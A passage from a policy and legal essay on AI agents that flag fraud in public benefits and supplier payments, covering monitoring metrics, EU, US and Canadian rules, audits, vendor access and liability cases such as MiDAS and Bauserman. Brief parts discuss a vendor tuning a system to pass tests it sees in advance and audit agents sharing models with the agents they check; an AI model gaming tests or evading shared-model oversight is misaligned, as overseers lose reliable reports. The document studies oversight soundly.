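| Missed cases | Irregular cases in a random sample of 3,000 unflagged payments | 8 or more, where 3 were expected | Reliance on the system as the only check |
| Group differences | Irregular cases among 50 random flags from each group or region | Fewer than 19, where 27 were expected | New flags in that group |
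| Successful appeals | Reversed actions as a share of all actions | More than 10%, or one ruling against the method | The action, or the method |
| Time to restore payment | Days from the stop until the money arrives | More than 5% of holds older than 30 days | New holds |

**Hit rate.** Accuracy is a poor substitute for the hit rate. The Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Artificial Intelligence Audit Guide* gives the example of a recruitment system that alerts its operators if accuracy falls below 80% or unusual patterns appear. In the million-payment example, the system is 95% accurate, but 85% of its flags are wrong. It would have to flag a fifth of all sound payments before its accuracy fell low enough to trigger an 80% alarm.

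If the system starts missing more cases, the agency should usually repair it rather than switch it off, since even more cases would be missed without it. But staff may have stopped checking for irregular payments in other ways. If the sample contains eight irregular payments, the agency should restart its other checks while it finds the cause. That many would appear by chance only about 1% of the time if nothing had changed.

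Differences between groups are harder to judge because two reasonable measures can conflict: the share of flags that are correct and the share of honest claimants who are flagged. Suppose 2% of claims in one group and 1% in another are irregular, and the system catches 90% of the irregular claims in each. If half its flags are correct in each group, it flags about 1.8% of honest claimants in the first group and 0.9% in the second. To equalize both measures, the agency would have to catch only about half as large a share of irregular claims in the first group as in the second. The agency should publish both measures for each group and explain the gap.

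A much lower hit rate in one group is a clearer warning, because it means the system flags those people on weaker evidence. Checking 50 flags per region would have caught the problem in Northern Ireland, where about 5 of the 50 would have been correct, but it would miss smaller gaps. Agencies also often lack data on ethnicity or disability, although the EU's 2026 amendments to its AI Act widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

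The limit for reversals on appeal depends on how many wronged people appeal. In the earlier example of a missed rent payment, stopping a payment was worthwhile only if the case was at least 60% likely to be irregular, so no more than 40% of stops should be wrong. If one in four wronged people appeals and wins, a 40% error rate would lead to reversals in 10% of stops. An agency can estimate the share who would win on appeal but never file by reinvestigating a random sample of stops that nobody appealed, and use this to work out what fraction of wronged people appeal. If a tribunal rules in even one appeal that a method is unlawful, the agency should stop using it on everyone while it decides whether to challenge the ruling.

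An agency should measure the time it takes to restore a payment from the day the payment stopped, not from the day the person proves her case. As with hit rates, the average for closed cases is misleading, and a count of the payments currently frozen gives an earlier warning. An agency that stops 100 payments a week and takes six weeks to resolve each one will have about 600 frozen at any time. If that number rises to 900 while new stops stay at 100 a week, people are waiting longer, even if the average for closed cases hasn't risen.

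When the agency stops the system, it also has to decide what happens to open cases. Halting new flags does not release the payments already frozen for the 900 people. The safest default is to release those payments unless an official has evidence that a particular one is wrong.

In EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), twelve national audit offices found that governments did not consistently build monitoring into their AI projects, and that performance indicators often focused on efficiency. An agent that flags more cases per hour can score better on efficiency even if it also produces more wrong flags.

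### The binding rules in December 2026

The EU, the United States and Canada all have binding rules that apply to some of these systems. Their coverage differs most for supplier checks and for data matches that use only fixed rules.

| | EU AI Act | US memo M-25-21 | Canada's directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force; duties for benefit systems start December 2, 2027 | In force; compliance deadline was April 3, 2026 | In force for systems developed or procured after April 1, 2020 |
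| Benefit decisions about individuals | Covered | Presumed covered | Covered |
| Checks on supplier invoices | Not covered | Not listed, but possibly covered | Unclear |
| Fixed-rule data matches | Generally not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Public record | Entry in an EU database | Annual inventory | Published impact assessment |

**European Union.** The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to judge whether individuals qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) also describe the category in terms of a natural person's eligibility. A search for duplicate invoices from companies falls outside it. Most tax checks probably do too, because the Act's preamble says that systems for tax authorities' administrative proceedings don't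 count as law enforcement systems. The guidelines are not binding and had no formal timetable for adoption when the Commission presented them in May, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*.

The Act exempts some preparatory tasks, but not systems that profile individuals. An agent that assesses whether a particular claimant looks fraudulent will usually be profiling that person and so won't be exempt, even if the agency argues that it only prepares case files and decides nothing.

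The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but legislators postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records 423 votes for it, 57 against and 174 abstentions on June 16. The law took effect on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Systems already on the market before December 2, 2027 come under the duties only if someone substantially modifies them later, although Orrick notes a separate rule for systems intended for public authorities. In the Act's original text, that rule gave older public-sector systems until August 2, 2030 to comply, whether or not they were modified.

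Even when the duties apply, they leave gaps. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the Act requires automatic logs but not protection against tampering. Agencies must keep the logs for at least six months, which is too short if they pursue debts from five years earlier, as in Robodebt. The provider of a benefits system also assesses its own compliance, with no outside body involved.

The US Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) binds federal agencies but not states or cities. It applies its strictest requirements to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights, safety or access to government services. It presumes AI to be high-impact when it is used to detect fraudulent use of government services or to decide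 whether someone remains eligible for a benefit.

The memo doesn't list supplier payments, but its general definition protects an "individual or entity". It might therefore cover a system that effectively shuts a company out of a government program, though probably not one that only queries duplicate invoices.

For high-impact uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and offer a timely human review and appeal where appropriate. Someone within the agency who did not develop the system must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system.

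An agency can avoid these requirements in several ways. It can determine in writing that the AI is not a principal basis for its decisions. Its chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the officer certifies them, so the IRS pilot might not have to meet the full requirements. The agency must publish a summary of each determination and waiver, which lets outsiders question them, but the memo gives the public no enforceable rights.

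FedScoop contacted 28 agencies after the April 2026 deadline. Some had complied, others had reclassified AI uses or still had work to do, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. A reclassification may be correct, but an agency that claims its officials decide independently of the AI should have evidence, such as how often those officials reject wrong flags planted as a test.

**Canada.** The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers "any system, tool, or statistical model" that a federal department uses to make an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client. Systems still being tested are exempt. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines administrative decisions as those that could affect legal rights, privileges or interests. Withholding payment for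 finished work would affect a supplier's interests, but a supplier is not obviously a client.

Before launch, the department must publish an assessment that determines the system's impact level. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes the directive as current. It adds that a privacy bill introduced in June 2026 sets some duties for automated decisions but deliberately leaves out AI in general.

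Canada's directive has the best wording for older, simpler systems. The US definition of AI excludes software that follows only human-written rules, and the preamble to the EU Act takes a similar approach. Robodebt divided annual income by 26, so neither law would treat a copy of it as AI, but Canada's directive would probably cover it. Agencies in other countries should apply the same safeguards to a data match as to an agent, because wrongly losing a benefit does the same harm whichever kind of software made the mistake.

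### Public registers

Auditors, journalists and affected people can use a register to find out that a system exists. Caputo reports that 445 (12%) of the 3,611 uses in the 2025 US inventory were high-impact. The Swiss Federal Audit Office's *International parallel audit on artificial intelligence* recommends making pioneering government AI projects visible to the public. It also warns of "shadow IT", software that staff develop or use without authorization, which will not appear in any register.

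Registers are less useful for judging whether a system works. The minimum practices in the US memo, for instance, don't include publishing an error rate. A useful entry for a fraud system would give the latest hit rate, the number of sound cases wrongly flagged, the time taken to restore payments and the name of the official in charge.

### What outside auditors can examine

The Swiss Federal Audit Office announced its *Guide to the Audit of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Administration* on July 3, 2026. The guide groups thirteen risk areas under trustworthiness, cost-effectiveness and competencies, and suggests questions for the planning, development and operation of a system. It applies to both purchased systems and those built in-house.

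Several of the guide's questions for auditors fit fraud agents closely. One is whether officials assess recommendations independently or simply accept them. With the sample record, an auditor could draw 50 upheld flags and check whether the official had opened the source documents. Another question is whether the agency has defined what AI components may do inside other systems. An auditor can compare an agent's written permissions with the log of what it did. A third question is who remains responsible after the agency retires the system, which matters if people are still appealing its flags.

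The guide sets no pass marks, uses a recruitment system as its running example, and lets auditors skip low-risk areas if they document why. An auditor could answer most of its questions from policies and interviews without discovering that 85% of flags are wrong. The audit should therefore include at least one test that examines the payments themselves, such as reinvestigating a random sample of flagged and unflagged cases.

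Public auditors have already done valuable work of this kind on older systems. The US Treasury's inspector general counted the legitimate returns that IRS filters had stopped, and Britain's National Audit Office traced how the Child Benefit checks had departed from their pilot. GAO's 2021 accountability framework for AI covers governance, data, performance and monitoring. EUROSAI's broader but less detailed parallel audit used more than 92 questions to compare how well governments had prepared for AI, so it is better evidence about strategies, budgets and staffing than about any system's errors.

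### Access to a vendor's system

An auditor's legal powers may stop at the agency, while the model, the prompts and some of the logs belong to a vendor. The agency has to secure access in the contract, because it has little leverage after it signs. Caputo recommends rights to audit the system, obtain its data and move to another supplier. For an agent, the contract should also require the vendor to:

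- identify the exact model behind each flag, and give notice before changing it;
- keep complete logs until the last appeal is over, and hand them over in a readable format;
- let auditors run their own test cases without showing them to the vendor first;
- allow disclosure to a court, under confidentiality if necessary;
- obtain the same commitments from the company that supplies the underlying model.

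The last clause matters because many vendors build agents on another company's model and can't promise access to something they don't control.

Under M-25-21, agencies that can't inspect a model can test it by querying the service and observing its output, or by giving test data to the vendor and receiving the results. Querying the service is better, because a vendor that sees the test in advance can tune the system to pass it. Both methods can measure how often a model makes mistakes, but they can't explain why.

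Vendors reasonably object that full access could expose trade secrets or weaken security. Confidential inspection addresses most of this concern. If a vendor still refuses to let anyone test the system, the agency should buy a different one.

### When the audit office uses agents itself

The Swiss Federal Audit Office publishes guidance on auditing AI, and two of its auditors have designed an audit agent. This is not improper, and auditors who use agents probably understand better how agents fail. But a conflict arises when the office has to judge an agency's agent using a similar one, or has a stake in showing that such agents work.

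Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that an auditor's agent needs the same scrutiny as the system it audits. They score an audit on who controls the auditor, which components the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. The lowest of the three scores is the audit's grade. An audit by a regulator's appointee therefore scores zero if the auditor uses the agency's model to check the agent's own account of its work.

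Their calculations illustrate how much shared components could matter. For the types of fault hardest to detect, an outside firm that uses the same model family as the agency would find and report only 8.9% of the faults that the agency's agent had missed. An internal team with different models, a rule-based check and secure records would find and report 51.6%. These figures come from assumed values, not real audits, and they leave out anything the human auditors might find on their own. They are better evidence that the internal team would find more faults than of how many more it would find.

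Official rules mostly do not cover this. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that a British government toolkit from September 2026 calls for testers who are independent of the project team, without addressing whether they use the same model. The US memo does not apply to GAO, because the legal definition of an agency excludes it. In the private sector, Britain's Financial Reporting Council reviewed the six largest audit firms and found that none formally monitored how automated tools affected the quality of their audits.

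An audit office that uses agents should keep the same records it demands from agencies and publish its own hit rate. A named auditor should sign every finding after checking the source documents. The office could invite another country's audit office to review its own agent. It should not help agencies choose or build their systems, since it would later have to audit its own advice.

### Should courts defer to audited systems?

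Caputo's proposal would give agencies a legal reason to do all this. The sample record explains one flag, while his dossier would describe the whole system, including its data, known weaknesses and responsible officials. It would also disclose what a vendor had refused to reveal, and whether human reviewers really use their discretion. The dossier would become part of the official record that a court examines when someone challenges a decision.

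An agency would have to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects whenever a change to the model was "material". A change would be material if it substantially altered the outcomes, the factors behind them, the effect on particular groups or the system's basic design. To check a change to a fraud agent, the agency could run the old and new versions on the same thousand past cases. If the new version flagged twice as many self-employed people, the change would be material even if the total number of flags stayed the same.

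If independent auditors confirmed that the agency had met set standards, courts would presume that the technical side of its decision was reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests had missed. Caputo argues that judges can't evaluate a model but can check whether somebody competent has done so. One audit could also support thousands of decisions, which would cost less than arguing about the technology in every case.

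The obvious objection is that there are too few capable auditors. All twelve countries in EUROSAI's audit reported a shortage of AI experts, and Heyaca and Pallotta found limited technical expertise inside audit institutions themselves. If courts defer before auditors can do the work, agencies will produce impressive records that nobody has properly tested, and wrongly flagged people will find it harder to win their cases. Caputo accepts that American audit bodies would need more investment, and that the proposal fails if the cost of auditing rises as fast as the complexity of the systems.

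Few public auditors can examine the internal workings of a language model, but any competent auditor can determine whether 200 flagged invoices were really duplicates. Courts could at first defer only on points that auditors have tested in this way, such as the share of flags that proved correct, and defer on more points as auditors gain expertise.

An excellent audit would be a good reason for a court to let the agency keep using the system. But, like a good hit rate, it would not show that the person in front of the court owes any money, so the court should not defer to the agency on that question.

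## Who is legally responsible for a wrong flag today

Suppose a mother receives $1,100 a month in housing benefit and sends the agency a payslip as proof of income. The payslip shows $1,400 for the month and $14,000 for the year so far. The agency's AI agent records $14,000 as her monthly wage and flags the case. An official reads the case file but doesn't open the payslip, and approves the flag. Her payments stop for three months, during which she pays $400 in late fees on her rent and $1,600 to move somewhere cheaper.

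A city's agent makes a similar mistake when it misreads a cleaning firm's invoice number and treats the invoice as already paid. An official approves the flag, and the firm waits three months for $8,400. It can't pay its only employee, who leaves, and it loses a client worth $5,000 in profit.

The mother and the firm can usually get the decision reversed and collect the money they were owed, $3,300 and $8,400 respectively. The mother's further $2,000 and the firm's $5,000 are much harder to recover from anyone. No court appears to have awarded damages for an AI agent's wrong flag, so the best guide is how courts have treated older software and ordinary official mistakes.

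### Getting the decision canceled

The mother's easiest route is an ordinary benefits appeal. In many countries a tribunal can decide the case afresh, so she only has to produce the payslip. She doesn't have to prove that the agent made the mistake, or even know that the agency used one. The main danger is missing the deadline, which is often one to three months.

The firm can sue for the contract price without showing that anyone was careless, and it can often claim interest. British law sets the rate for late commercial payments at 8 percentage points above the Bank of England's base rate, and US federal agencies owe interest under the Prompt Payment Act. At 8%, three months' interest on $8,400 is $168. The mother may get no interest, because the US government pays it only where a statute provides for it.

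Even without an appeal on the facts, a court can review whether the decision had a proper legal basis. The agency must have the power to make the decision, the right person must make it, and the reasons must be ones the statute allows. Robodebt failed on the last point. US courts now examine such questions more closely because, as Caputo recounts, the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* ruling ended judicial deference to agencies' interpretations of law.

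When an agency uses software, it can be unclear who made the decision. A British statute of 1998 allows a computer to make social security decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. Without such a law, a court may find that no decision was made. In *Pintarich* (2018), an Australian taxpayer relied on a letter, generated from a template, that seemed to waive interest on his tax debt. The Federal Court held by two to one that the tax office had not decided to waive it, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching that decision. This reasoning defeated the taxpayer, but the mother could use it against an official who clicked "approve" without thinking. She would probably fail, since a recorded approval is much better evidence of a decision than a template letter.

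A recent US ruling on spending cuts made with a chatbot's help also depended partly on who had authority. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal funding body, ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million at the direction of DOGE. DOGE staff had used ChatGPT, a chatbot and not an agent, to decide which grants promoted diversity, equity and inclusion. They didn't tell it how they defined that term, according to Kornfield's *Judge Rules DOGE's Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*. A letter to one recipient said the NEH was "repurposing its funding allocations" to further the president's agenda, according to PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*.

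On May 7, 2026, Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, permanently blocked the grant terminations. She found that they violated free speech and equal protection and that no statute authorized them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026). The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026) reports that she also criticized the government for using AI to pick the grants and then blaming the AI for the results. But none of her three grounds depended on the use of AI, so the terminations would have been just as unlawful if DOGE staff had compiled the same list by hand for the same reasons.

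The grants were not suspected of fraud, so the ruling offers only indirect guidance on wrong flags. No court appears to have issued a comparable ruling on a benefit or contract ended after a language model flagged it, including the contracts in the Veterans Affairs review.

The grant recipients won their case, but the ruling did not immediately bring them money. The Authors Guild (2026), whose members were among the plaintiffs, reports that the court reinstated every grant. Particle News' *Federal Judge Blocks DOGE's NEH Grant Cancellations as Unconstitutional* reports that the government had to withdraw the termination notices but did not have to pay anything immediately. This is consistent with an August 2025 Supreme Court order in a dispute over health research grants, which indicated that claims for payment under terminated federal grants probably belong in a separate court, the Court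 of Federal Claims. A recipient might therefore need one lawsuit to cancel the termination and another to get paid.

### Why compensation is harder to get

To have the decision cancelled, the mother has to show that it was wrong or unlawful. To recover her $2,000, she generally also has to show that the agency owed her a legal duty of care, that it was careless, that its carelessness caused her loss, and that the law compensates that kind of loss. Immunity can still defeat the claim.

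In *Northern Territory v Mengel* (1995), Australia's High Court held that an unlawful official act doesn't entitle its victim to damages merely because it caused a loss. Government inspectors, acting in good faith, had restricted the movement of a family's cattle without legal power to do so, and the family lost money.

Judges have two main reasons for this caution. Restoring a benefit costs the agency only what it should have paid anyway, while damages take money from other public purposes. Officials who fear lawsuits may also hesitate to stop fraudulent payments. The objection is that if the agency only has to pay arrears, the people it wrongly flags bear most of the losses its mistakes cause.

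British courts are especially reluctant to find that a public body owes a duty of care when the harm is purely financial. In *Rowley* (2007) the Court of Appeal held that the Child Support Agency owed no such duty to the parents and children who relied on it, because the legislation provided its own remedies. In *Jain* (2009) a health authority had a nursing home closed at once, without notice and on poor grounds. The owners won their appeal months later, but by then the closure had ruined their business, and the House of Lords refused them damages for negligence. The Human Rights Act, which took effect after the closure, allows damages for wrongful interference with possessions, which can include benefits and a company's property. But a claimant normally has only one year to sue, and courts award money only where other remedies aren't enough.

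Claimants can do better in other European countries. In Germany the state is liable when an official carelessly breaches a duty owed to a particular person, and this covers financial loss, but a person who carelessly failed to appeal in time loses the claim. French courts used to require gross fault for many errors by the tax authority, but since 2011 ordinary fault has been enough.

In the EU, the mother could also claim compensation under the GDPR, and the British version is similar. Article 82 gives individuals a right to compensation, including from public bodies, for financial or other harm caused by a breach of the regulation. The Court of Justice has held that a claimant must show that the breach caused harm, however minor. Since personal data must be accurate, the mother could argue that recording a wage she never earned was a breach. It is uncertain whether a court would agree if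 the agency had reasonable checks and corrected the figure promptly. She might have a stronger case if the decision was unlawfully automated. The firm can't claim under Article 82 if it is a company.

### Suing the government in the United States

Under sovereign immunity, a government can't be sued for money without its consent. The federal government has consented to many negligence claims through the Federal Tort Claims Act, but not to claims based on officials' policy judgments or on assessing or collecting taxes. An agency would probably argue that choosing an AI agent and deciding how thoroughly officials check it are policy judgments. Failing to open a payslip looks more like ordinary carelessness, but the benefit statute may still rule out damages.

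*Schweiker v. Chilicky* (1988) is close to the mother's case. Federal reviews had wrongly ended disability benefits for several people, who later won them back with back payments. They sued the officials responsible, seeking damages for the hardship they had suffered in the meantime. The Supreme Court refused to allow the claim because Congress had created an elaborate appeals system that did not include such damages. According to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022), *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) all but ended damages claims that rest directly on the federal Constitution without authorization from Congress.

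State agencies have their own immunity in federal court, and Section 1983, the main federal civil rights statute, doesn't allow damages against a state. It allows them against a city only if the city's policy or custom caused the violation. A written procedure that lets the AI agent stop payments before anyone gets notice would probably qualify, but a single misread document usually would not. A city may therefore be more likely to be liable for its design choices than for an individual official's mistake.

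### How the Michigan system decided who had committed fraud

The fullest American record of what happens when people sue over automated fraud findings comes from Michigan's unemployment agency. The agency's Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which started in October 2013, followed fixed rules and was neither a scoring model nor an AI agent. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, described how the system worked.

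When MiDAS flagged a claim, it sent the claimant a questionnaire with a multiple-choice question. Certain answers produced a finding of fraud, and so did failing to reply. The system then sent notices of the finding. If the claimant did not protest within 30 days, the finding became final, and the agency could demand repayment with penalties. It collected by refusing new benefits, taking tax refunds or deducting money from wages. For many claimants, no official ever checked the finding.

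Many people never saw the questions. The agency often posted them to online accounts that people had stopped using when their benefits ended, sometimes years earlier.

The wage data could also be misleading, because employers reported wages by the quarter and the agency averaged them over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual income. Officials did not reliably catch the mistake. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers 14,454 findings in which staff had played some part. The agency reversed 6,872 of them, and averaged wages were the reason for 72% of the reversals.

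In August 2015, the agency stopped letting the system decide fraud cases by itself. The best-known error rate, 93%, comes from the agency's first review of those cases, which found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*, 2017). The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (August 2017) gives a fuller count.

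| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups | 62,784 | about 70% |

The 85% figure is better for the system's own decisions because it covers nearly twice as many of them. The gap between the two groups doesn't prove that investigators halved the errors, since the agency may have sent them different kinds of cases. The table leaves out 4,955 cases that people had already settled by appealing.

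The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The system had classified error as fraud, which carried heavy penalties. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that people lost homes and cars, went bankrupt, and still failed credit checks years later.

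### Damages against the state: *Bauserman*

Grant Bauserman collected unemployment benefits until March 2014. That December, the agency told him he had committed fraud and owed $19,910. He protested on time through the agency's website. The agency took his tax refund in June 2015 anyway, then read the information he had sent and agreed he had done nothing wrong. On September 30, 2015, it declared its findings "null and void", and it later returned his money.

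The agency canceled its decision after ten months, but compensation took more than eight years. Bauserman had filed a class action three weeks before the cancellation, and the state fought it on two main grounds, both of which reached the Michigan Supreme Court.

The state first argued that the claims were too late, because Michigan law required claimants to act within six months. In 2019 the court ruled that the period began when the agency took a person's property, not when it sent the notice. Bauserman had therefore acted in time, as had Teddy Broe, who had missed the agency's messages in an old online account. Karl Williams had not, so he was out of the case.

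The second argument was that the state constitution did not allow damages. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected it by four votes to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). The majority held that people can claim damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights, with two exceptions. These are when the constitution gives another branch of government the job of enforcing the right, and when another branch already provides an adequate remedy, meaning one that protects the right at least as well as a lawsuit would.

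The agency said its appeals process was such a remedy. The court disagreed, because an appeal could settle whether Bauserman was entitled to benefits but could not redress the taking of his property without a fair hearing. The court let him and Broe sue even though they already had their money back. The mother could make the same argument about her $2,000, even after the agency had paid her $3,300 in arrears.

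The majority also held that the state is responsible for its employees' actions, whether or not they were following official policy. The mother would therefore not have to show that careless approvals were routine, although she would have to if she sued a city under the federal statute. She would still have to show that the state violated the constitution by taking her property without due process, and a misread payslip alone would not prove that.

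Justice Viviano argued in dissent that only the legislature can create a right to damages, and that the majority's test gives the legislature little guidance on what remedy would be adequate. The majority cited a 2017 Iowa decision that described state courts as "nearly equally divided" on the issue. Iowa's highest court had allowed such claims in that decision but reversed itself in 2023.

Michigan agreed to settle for $20 million in October 2022, and a judge gave final approval on January 29, 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). About 3,200 people shared the money (Bridge Michigan, 2024), an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. Their lawyer said they would all recover more than they had lost.

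Those 3,200 were about 8% of the roughly 40,000 people wrongly accused. Almost 10,000 had applied through the lawyers' website, according to WXYZ's *3,000+ Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud*. To qualify, a person had to have paid the agency or lost a tax refund without a chance to be heard (Michigan Public, *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement*, 2023), so someone who spent a year fighting a false accusation without losing money to the agency got nothing from the settlement.

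The ruling also matters for newer systems. Michigan now uses Google's Vertex AI in a "case reader" for food-benefit applications, according to Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). The state says all applications remain subject to review. If the state takes away benefits without a fair hearing, the people affected can now sue it for damages unless the legislature has provided an adequate remedy.

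### Can the official be sued?

Another group of Michigan claimants filed a federal lawsuit, *Cahoo*, against the people and companies behind MiDAS. The original defendants were nineteen agency employees and three contractors.

State officials in such cases can claim qualified immunity. The Institute for Justice's *Unaccountable* (2023), a study by a law firm that campaigns against the doctrine, explains that this immunity protects officials from lawsuits over constitutional rights unless those rights were "clearly established". In practice, a victim often has to find an earlier published ruling that the same conduct in the same circumstances was unconstitutional.

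The claimants succeeded at first. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit held that, if their allegations were true, any reasonable official would have known that people must have notice and a chance to be heard before losing benefits. The court relied on *Goldberg v. Kelly* and said the software's novelty made no difference.

By 2023 the trial judge had refused to let the case proceed as a class action, and only four claimants remained. The evidence showed that the agency had accused them of fraud only after their benefits had ended, sent them notices with a right to appeal, and taken money from them months or years later. No earlier ruling had clearly established that this sequence was unlawful, so the court granted immunity to the last two officials, Sharon Moffett-Massey, the agency's former director, and Stephen Geskey, who had run its policy group.

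Bauserman won his argument about the deadline because the harm came when the agency took his refund, not when it sent the notice. But the *Cahoo* claimants lost for nearly the same reason, since notices that arrived before the harm counted as advance warning. Judge Batchelder, dissenting, thought the harm came with the fraud finding and would have let a jury decide whether the two officials were responsible.

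The majority criticized MiDAS, writing that it did not make sense to let a computer program make findings about a person's intent. But officials are liable under Section 1983 only for what they did themselves, and the evidence did not connect these two officials with faults such as the failure to follow up on returned mail. Dividing a system's work among many teams can therefore leave no individual liable for its worst failures.

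The mother has a better case than the *Cahoo* claimants on one point, because the agency stopped payments she was still receiving. If it did so without notice, the 2019 reasoning applies directly. But the official only approved the flag. If someone else designed the process that stopped her money before she could reply, the official may not have caused that violation, and the designer may never have heard of her case. The firm's case is weaker than the mother's, because US courts usually treat a late payment under an ordinary contract as a contract dispute rather than a constitutional one.

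Simple carelessness rarely makes an official personally liable. When a US federal employee is careless at work, the government generally replaces them as the defendant. In Germany, the state pays and can reclaim the money from the official only if they acted intentionally or with gross negligence. In Britain and Australia, officials can be sued for misusing their office, a claim called misfeasance in public office, but the claimant must prove bad faith. An official acts in bad faith if they intend harm, know that the act is unlawful and will probably cause harm, or are recklessly indifferent to both. An official who trusted a case file has not acted in bad faith, but a manager who kept the agent running after lawyers advised that its method was unlawful might have. The claimants who reopened the Robodebt class action relied on this kind of claim.

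Officials can also face consequences at work. Michigan moved Moffett-Massey from her post to "special projects" in January 2017 (Associated Press, 2017). The reassignment cost the state almost no money and did not help the claimants.

### Claims against the vendor

The mother has no contract with the company that supplied the agent. She could sue the company for negligence, but courts in the United States, Britain and Australia rarely make a defendant compensate a stranger for purely financial losses. The company will also point out that an official made the decision.

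Two of the companies in *Cahoo*, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions, had helped develop and introduce MiDAS. The claimants avoided the limits on negligence by arguing that the companies had acted for the state and so shared responsibility for violating due process. In 2021 a federal judge allowed that claim to proceed, according to the Detroit Free Press' *Judge* (2021). By 2023, SAS, the company named first in the case, no longer faced claims.

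The four claimants dropped the claim in January 2024, before it reached trial (Muyskens, 2024, *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*). They settled for $180,000, an average of $45,000 each before any legal fees, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. Both companies said they would have won, and FAST said the claimants had conceded that it was not responsible for their harm. Michigan had paid FAST more than $51 million since 2011, according to Bridge Detroit's *He took down Michigan's unemployment system. Now, he's struggling to fix it*. The settlement was about a third of one percent of that amount.

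The settlement sets no precedent on whether vendors are liable. The 2021 ruling helps future claimants only where there was a constitutional violation and the vendor was closely involved in it. An agent's vendor might be more exposed to liability than FAST was in one respect, because MiDAS's rules reflected the agency's choices and agency staff wrote many of its forms, whereas a misread payslip is a fault in the product itself. Even so, the agency using the agent chose to let an official approve the flag without opening the document.

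### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, even if they were not careless, and explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. An agency that develops an agent for its own use can count as its manufacturer.

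The mother's lost payments are not damage under the directive, which covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. According to its preamble, purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not create liability by themselves. The false wage in the agency's database doesn't count as corrupted data either, because the agency uses that database professionally.

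If losing her home caused diagnosed depression, she could claim for the illness, including treatment and lost earnings. The official's approval would not reduce the vendor's liability to her, because the directive rules out a reduction when a third party's act contributed to the damage. But she would still have to show that the agent lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and a court might not consider an occasional misread payslip a safety defect.

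If the cleaning firm is a company, it can't claim, because only natural persons can. A self-employed cleaner could claim for an illness but not for the unpaid invoice or the lost client.

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, partly by letting courts presume that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output. Because it left the definition of damage to national law, it could have covered financial loss and helped companies as well as individuals. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October.

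The withdrawn proposal would probably not have helped in either of these two cases, although people sometimes describe its withdrawal as the loss of a remedy for wrong automated decisions. Its preamble excluded harm from a human decision where the AI system had only supplied information or advice, on the grounds that such harm is no harder to trace than any other. If an official had approved the agent's flag, however carelessly, the directive would not have applied.

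In the EU, the mother's better claim against a vendor is under the GDPR, if the vendor handled her data for the agency. But the vendor is liable only if it broke a duty that the regulation places on such suppliers or ignored the agency's lawful instructions, so it may not be liable for an honest misreading.

### Redress without a lawsuit

For losses as small as $2,000, a complaint is usually more realistic than a lawsuit. In Britain the mother could ask the agency for compensation, then take the case to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman through her member of Parliament. The ombudsman can't force a government department to pay, but departments usually follow its recommendations. Australia has a scheme that can compensate people harmed by defective administration even when the government isn't legally liable, but payment is discretionary.

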